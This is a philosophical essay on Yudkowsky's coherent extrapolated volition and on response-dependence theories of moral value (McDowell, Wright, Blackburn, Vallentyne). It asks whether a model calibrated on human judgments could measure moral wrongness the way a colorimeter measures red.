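In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI, far more capable than any at the time, should work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it. This is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. It covers everything people want, including their moral views.

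In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would have the AI conclude that, by his own standards, Fred doesn't really want Steve dead.

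This suggests using the ideal that people themselves would choose. It is more flexible than Firth's fixed list, but it gives people's present ideals a lot of influence. A slaveholder who is ashamed of pitying his slaves might wish to be a harder man. If the AI made him more like the person he wished to be, it would remove the pity that might have changed his mind. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that knowing more would also change what the man wished to be. That may be true, but nobody has observed it.

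Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be doubtful. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred is equally likely to come to want either of two things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it; at a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious; and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

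Longer extrapolations are also generally harder to check. Researchers can test a short one by explaining it to Fred and asking whether he agrees. To test a medium one, they would have to educate him, and they might persuade him of their own views instead. They can't test a long one at all. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to be more cautious about distant results, and more willing to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our wishes, extrapolated very far, would include treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't now grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

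The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, though a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop or call a programmer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, likewise limits the AI to what most existing people would want after such improvements. It recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. Yudkowsky's proposal is best read as an early sketch, since he revised parts of it within days and wrote that he might scrap it the following year.

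### Would everyone arrive at the same place?

Such a plan gives one answer only if people's improved responses converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become the next chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about simulated patterns on a grid. We can't easily say what either would want after learning everything, and we can be even less sure that they would want the same thing. Yudkowsky admits a related problem for the designers, who could reasonably define an improved wish in different ways. Those definitions might lead to different end points or to much the same one.

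The order in which people learn things could matter as much as where they begin. Suppose that lesson A moves a person's approval of some practice halfway to 100, and lesson B moves it halfway to 0. Two people both start at 50:

- A, then B: 50 → 75 → 37.5
- B, then A: 50 → 25 → 62.5

The two people have had the same lessons in a different order, but one ends up mostly against the practice and the other mostly for it. In this example, starting points hardly matter in the long run, because each lesson halves the gap between two people who take it together. A gap of 100 shrinks to about 0.1 after ten lessons. But the last lesson always has the most influence. Real people may instead interpret everything in the light of what they learned first.

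Full information doesn't remove this problem, because a person has to receive it in some order. Sobel's ice cream testers can change the order of flavors and clear their palates in between, but the effects of earlier experiences often can't be undone. He points out that someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a given kiss would have been like as her first. Similarly, a person who has worked in a slaughterhouse for years can no longer see it as a newcomer does, and it isn't obvious which view is better informed.

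Researchers could test whether there is a single idealized response by teaching several groups the same material in different orders. If the groups ended up agreeing, that would be some evidence that there is one, although they could still share a bias that none of the material corrected. If they disagreed, a model should report the range of opinions people reach and which orders lead to each opinion, since a single figure would be misleading. Yudkowsky's AI would then have to leave the question for people to decide.

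## Does a wrong act merely cause disapproval, or deserve it?

Suppose that everyone would disapprove of the same acts once they were informed, impartial and calm, and that a model predicted perfectly which acts those were. One could still ask whether the acts deserve disapproval. By contrast, if a tomato looks red to normal people in good light, there is no further question of whether it deserves to look red.

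John McDowell compares values with colors in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), but he also points out this difference between them. A color merely causes a certain experience, whereas a virtue *merits*, or deserves, approval. *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) summarizes his proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. The formula for red contains no words like "merited" or "appropriate".

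An act can cause disapproval without deserving it, and deserve it without causing it:

| | Most people disapprove | Most people don't disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves disapproval | Torturing a dog for fun | Owning slaves, in a slaveholding society |
| It doesn't deserve disapproval | Marrying someone of another race, in a segregated society | Reading a newspaper |

An instrument calibrated on people's responses could show what people would disapprove of but not whether they should, so it can distinguish the columns of this table but not the rows.

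Asking the panel whether the act *deserves* disapproval would only produce more of the panel's responses. In the slaveholding society, most people would answer that slavery deserves none. According to *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism*, when someone responds to an act in the way it merits, part of the explanation is that things are as they rationally ought to be. We can explain a colorimeter's success without appealing to how things rationally ought to be.

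It is hard to say what merit is. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be too strange to exist, and McDowell compared them with colors partly to answer him. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) finds two readings of that answer, one that keeps values real but leaves Mackie's argument unanswered, and another that answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt. Someone building an instrument to judge morality has a similar problem. If merit is something beyond all our responses, data about responses are at best indirect evidence of it, but if it is only a further response, a society that sees nothing wrong with slavery can't be mistaken about what slavery merits.

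### When outrage wears off

Elijah Millgram argues that if wrongness were like color, familiarity would make evil acts less evil. He compares evil acts with jokes, because David Wiggins treats being funny as a property that depends on our amusement. A joke no longer amuses us by the hundredth telling, and we can accept that it isn't funny anymore. By the same reasoning, a hundredth holocaust would leave people indifferent, so it wouldn't be evil. Millgram thinks that defining evil as what merits outrage, rather than what causes it, only delays the problem, since our sense of what merits outrage could fade in the same way.

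In *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, McCauley (2007) defends McDowell and Wiggins. One of his replies is that they don't think moral situations repeat themselves as knock-knock jokes do. This reply is weak, because a second massacre can shock people less even if it differs from the first in some details. A better reply is that only a good judge's response counts. Someone with a developed sense of humor may tire of knock-knock jokes but not of an Oscar Wilde play, and a virtuous person won't be indifferent to another holocaust.

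An instrument's makers would need a practical version of this reply. Panelists who rate 200 descriptions of torture may well give milder ratings by the end. Color judgments have a similar problem, since staring at a bright red wall changes how the next thing looks. Researchers can solve it by letting people rest their eyes, and they could likewise use fresh panelists for moral questions. But a faded response isn't always worse. A first-year medical student may be appalled to see a surgeon cut into a child, while the surgeon stopped being appalled years ago, and the surgeon's response is the better one. To know whether repetition has dulled a response or corrected it, we have to decide what response the act deserves.

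### Does the best opinion settle what is wrong?

Crispin Wright's test, part of which distinguished red from square, also applies to morality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in full, the test asks whether the best opinion, meaning the one a suitable judge forms in good conditions, *settles* the facts or only *detects* them. It settles them only if the "if and only if" claim that links the property to the judge's opinion meets four conditions:

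1. **A priority:** Anyone who has the concept can know the claim by reflection.
2. **Substantiality:** The description of the judge and the circumstances doesn't amount to "whatever it takes".
3. **Independence:** The description doesn't presuppose which things have the property.
4. **The extremal condition:** There is no better explanation of why the claim meets the other conditions, as there is for pain.

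Wright thinks red passes the test. We can check for daylight, attention and normal eyes without knowing what color anything is. Researchers leave a color-blind man off the panel because his eyes differ from most people's, and they can do this without first deciding which things are red.

Square, which fails the a priority condition, also has trouble meeting the independence condition. A square tabletop can look like a rhombus from one side, so the judge has to walk around it, and the table must keep its shape while they do. This requirement presupposes that the table has a shape before anyone judges it. Wright suggests that several people could look from different sides at once, but square would still fail the a priority condition.

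Wright's moral example is a remark by a man called Jones, which may have been culpably insensitive. The judge has to examine Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen, make no mistake of fact or logic, consider everything morally relevant and pay full attention. This is not enough, because a clear-headed bully could do most of it and still see nothing wrong with the remark. So Wright adds that the judge must be "a morally-suitable subject", with the right principles, intuitions or sentiments.

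This addition violates independence, because we can't tell who is morally suitable without some prior view of which remarks are insensitive. It also violates substantiality, because a judge with the right principles and sentiments seems certain to get the answer right. Jaffro similarly objects that a theory of humor presupposes what it was meant to explain if it lists a sense of the comic among the normal conditions for judging jokes.

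We could instead describe the judge in neutral terms, as Roderick Firth tried to do with his ideal observer. The claim may then meet the conditions of independence and substantiality, but probably no one can know it by reflection. An observer could know everything, favor nobody and never lose her temper, yet care far more about good order than about hurt feelings. She might find Jones's remark acceptable, and it isn't obvious that she would be right. Firth requires his observer to be normal in other respects, but in a slaveholding society the normal person is at ease with slavery. We could also require compassion, but if we choose it over a love of order because it makes people better moral judges, we are relying on a moral view again.

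Choosing an instrument's standard is therefore already a moral decision. Suppose Jones had joked about a colleague's stammer, and researchers asked three panels about it, with these invented results:

| Panel | Share who call the joke culpably insensitive |
|---|---|
| A random sample of adults | 40% |
| People who score highly on a test of compassion | 65% |
| People who stammer | 80% |

Even if a model predicted all three figures perfectly, the figures wouldn't show which panel to use. Lighting designers also have to choose a group when they light a home for the elderly, but they only have to ask who will live with the lights, without deciding which group has better eyes.

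Wright concludes that moral qualities are like neither colors nor shapes. An object's shape is connected to its other physical qualities, such as its size and solidity, and evolution can help explain why our eyes are good at detecting it. Wright sees no comparable explanation of how we could detect moral value. The "Cornell realists", American philosophers who think that moral properties reduce to natural ones or consist of them, could reply that natural properties have plenty of effects. But if Wright is correct, the makers of a moral instrument can't check it against a consensus of normal people, as the makers of monitors did, or against independent physical evidence, as the makers of thermometers did.

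### Blackburn's six differences

Simon Blackburn's 1985 paper "Errors and the Phenomenology of Value" lists six differences between moral qualities and qualities such as color. Kodama summarizes them in *サイモン・ブラックバーン「錯誤と価値の現象」* ("Simon Blackburn's 'Errors and the Phenomenology of Value'"). Three of the differences challenge McDowell's theory but do little to weaken the argument about instruments.

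Blackburn notes that people can talk about red roses without knowing that a thing's color depends on its physical properties, which science had to discover. But someone who calls a person good has to understand that something else about her makes her good. Testers can therefore check a model with two cases that differ only in the names of the people involved. If the names don't matter morally, the model should give the same verdict on both.

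Another difference is that we call people good in a particular role, such as father or commander, but we don't call things red in a role. An instrument can handle this if its users specify the role. Color words also depend a little on what they describe, since the color we call red in hair would be odd on a fire truck.

Blackburn also objects that if we perceived wrongness as we perceive color, a person could notice it and not care. He thinks this can't happen, because moral qualities are essentially practical. If he is right, a model without concerns doesn't perceive wrongness, but it might still identify wrong acts, as a colorimeter identifies red without seeing it.

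His other three differences are more damaging. One, which raises Wright's problem of the suitable judge again, is that scientists can study defects of the eye or tongue, but the defects of character that make people blind to moral qualities aren't a scientific matter. An optician can keep color-blind people off a panel, but a psychologist who measures how little remorse someone feels has to take a moral view to call that blindness.

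Blackburn also argues that moral practices vary much more between societies than color judgments do, and that many moral judgments are "essentially contestable". Two people can both understand the word "fair" and still argue about which taxes are fair. A panel's average rating can then be misleading. If half a panel rates the unfairness of a tax at 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 8, the average is 5, a rating that no one on the panel gave.

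An instrument could instead report that the judges are split. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne, 1995) discusses a simple theory on which an act is wrong if all the relevant judges would disapprove of it, permissible if all would approve, and otherwise neither. Vallentyne thinks such a theory is acceptable if few acts are neither, but not if many are. Similarly, an instrument that usually reported a split wouldn't be much use.

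The most damaging difference between color and morality is what happens when everyone's responses change. Blackburn holds that if everything that now looks blue came to look red to everyone, there would be no blue things left. But if everyone came to think mistreating animals was permissible, he says, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". He adds that a person can trust her judgment that a rose is red partly because most people in good light agree with her. Agreement can't support moral judgments in the same way if the whole group may have deteriorated.

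McDowell thinks some explanations work by showing that a response made sense. For example, I might say that something startled me because it merited that response. Blackburn objects that this merely repeats the question and doesn't tell us what we want to know, which is how moral responses fit into the natural world. Kodama doubts that this criticism is decisive, because Blackburn never addresses the deeper disagreement about how to interpret Locke's distinction between primary and secondary qualities. McDowell's kind of explanation may be good in conversation, but it is little help to an engineer. She has nothing to check if she is told that a model rated an act as wrong because the act merits disapproval.

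### What if everyone's responses change?

Many philosophers reject Blackburn's claim about blue things because they tie color to people's actual present responses, as in the case of the surgeons who swap everyone's experiences of red and green. This is called rigidification. Peter Railton, who uses it in *Red, Bitter, Good* (1998), treats the resulting independence from changes in our sensibilities as a kind of objectivity. So a thing's color may stay the same even if everyone's responses change, as wrongness does in Blackburn's example. Rigidification is less natural for taste, because if everybody's tongue changed so that sugar tasted like aspirin, it would be odd to insist that cake was still sweet.

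In morality, rigidification addresses the problem Vallentyne calls "depraved reactions". If wrongness depended on how each society responds at the time, torture for fun would be permissible in any society that approved of it, which he thinks is crazy. He finds such a theory less implausible when we assess people from their own perspective. A historian might want an instrument calibrated to 1750 to learn how a merchant's contemporaries saw his conduct. But if we want to know whether the merchant acted wrongly, a fixed standard gives the same answer whichever century he lived in.

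Vallentyne argues that theories that fix the standard are really forms of objectivism. He compares "wrong" to "water." People first identified water as the clear liquid that they drink and that flows in rivers, but it turned out to be H₂O. If the rivers someday contained a different clear liquid, that liquid wouldn't be water. Now suppose that people today, under the chosen conditions, would disapprove of exactly those acts that cause needless pain. "Wrong" would then refer to causing needless pain, even in a world where nobody minded it. Our responses would only help us identify the property.

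His argument assumes that two properties are identical if they necessarily go together, and that a long list such as "causes needless pain or breaks a promise or…" counts as a single property. Spencer M. Smith opposes this kind of "collapsing" of response-dependent properties into the properties that underlie them (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024).

If Vallentyne is right, an instrument's makers could stop consulting people once they had found the underlying property. The instrument's readings could then take precedence over the judgment of a whole society that had turned cruel, as a thermometer's reading takes precedence over how warm something feels to the hand. Unfortunately, they would also take precedence over the judgment of a society that had become kinder. Suppose that over the next century, disapproval of keeping hens in small cages rises from 20 percent of people to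 90 percent, while disapproval of public executions falls from 95 percent to 30 percent. Suppose also that the first change is progress and the second is decline.

| Practice | Disapproval today | Disapproval in a century | Fixed instrument, in a century | Updated instrument, in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caging hens | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Public executions | 95% | 30% | 95% | 30% |

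The fixed instrument is unaffected by the decline but misses the progress, while the updated one reflects both. The makers could update only the judgments about hens, but then they would have to decide for themselves which change was progress. Color scientists avoid this problem because they revised the 1931 table to correct errors in how it described people's eyes, not because people's eyes had changed.

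A better design would fix the instrument to people's *idealized* responses instead. If people today would condemn the cages once they knew how hens suffer in them, the instrument could classify the cages as wrong a century before most people did. It could therefore anticipate moral progress that comes from learning facts. But suppose people today would not mind the cages even if they knew everything about hens, while their great-grandchildren do mind because they care more about animals. The instrument would then classify the great-grandchildren's judgment as mistaken. It is hard to know how much past moral progress came from caring more, since people who turned against slavery may have learned more about it, come to care more about slaves, or both.

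Rigidification also fails to settle disagreements with beings whose sentiments differ from ours. Koons imagines aliens with very different emotions. Suppose they approve of kicking dogs. Humans can tie the word "wrong" to actual human responses, but the aliens can tie their own moral words to their own responses. When they call kicking dogs right and we call it wrong, both statements may be true. Or, as Koons suggests, they may practice "schmorality", and we and they are talking about different things.

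We could accept this about color. An alien with different eyes makes no mistake in reasoning, and Railton calls the sensibilities behind color perception "rationally optional". Few people would accept it about aliens who kicked dogs. If kicking dogs merits disapproval no matter who is watching, as McDowell's view allows, the aliens lack a response that they ought to have. This is closer to what most people think, but the aliens could claim that we lack the proper response. An instrument calibrated on either species would match that species' judgments.

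### Is seeing wrongness like seeing sadness?

McCauley points out that McDowell and Wiggins offer an analogy and don't claim that values *are* secondary qualities. The analogy is meant to show that a property involving a human sensibility can still be real, and that people can be mistaken about it. This modest aim may protect their theory from many of Blackburn's objections. But it doesn't help the argument for instruments, which needs the comparison to hold where it seems to fail. For color, normal people set the standard, and anyone can check the conditions without already knowing the answer.

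*Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* instead compares seeing moral value to seeing that another person is sad or happy. Seeing emotion shares the features that made color attractive to McDowell and Wiggins. It involves a response on our part, yet we can be wrong about what another person feels. We also often see an emotion immediately, without working it out from evidence.

In other ways, perceiving emotion is more like moral judgment than perceiving color is. Someone who takes a bride's tears for grief can try to see them as tears of joy, just as someone can try to see a harsh remark as honest, but nobody can try to see a white wall as black. People can also reflect on their first reaction to an act, look for reasons that support it, and gradually learn to react differently. We expect everyone to go on developing their moral and emotional sensitivity throughout life, and we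 call people wise for being especially good at this, but not for being good at telling colors apart. Seeing emotions also requires concepts, and Wittgenstein called this kind of perception "half visual experience, half thought".

These are real advantages for a theory of moral perception. They also suggest that an instrument should learn from the judgments people reach after discussion and second thoughts, not from their first reactions. But the comparison is between *seeing* emotions and *seeing* values, and it doesn't make sadness depend on how a person looks to others. If all the wedding guests think the bride is grieving, she can correct them. It is therefore no puzzle how a model could recognize emotions in faces better than human observers do, and researchers could test the model by asking people how they feel. No one's report can settle in the same way whether an act was wrong. The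 colleague with the stammer can report that Jones's joke humiliated him, but that doesn't settle whether Jones was to blame.
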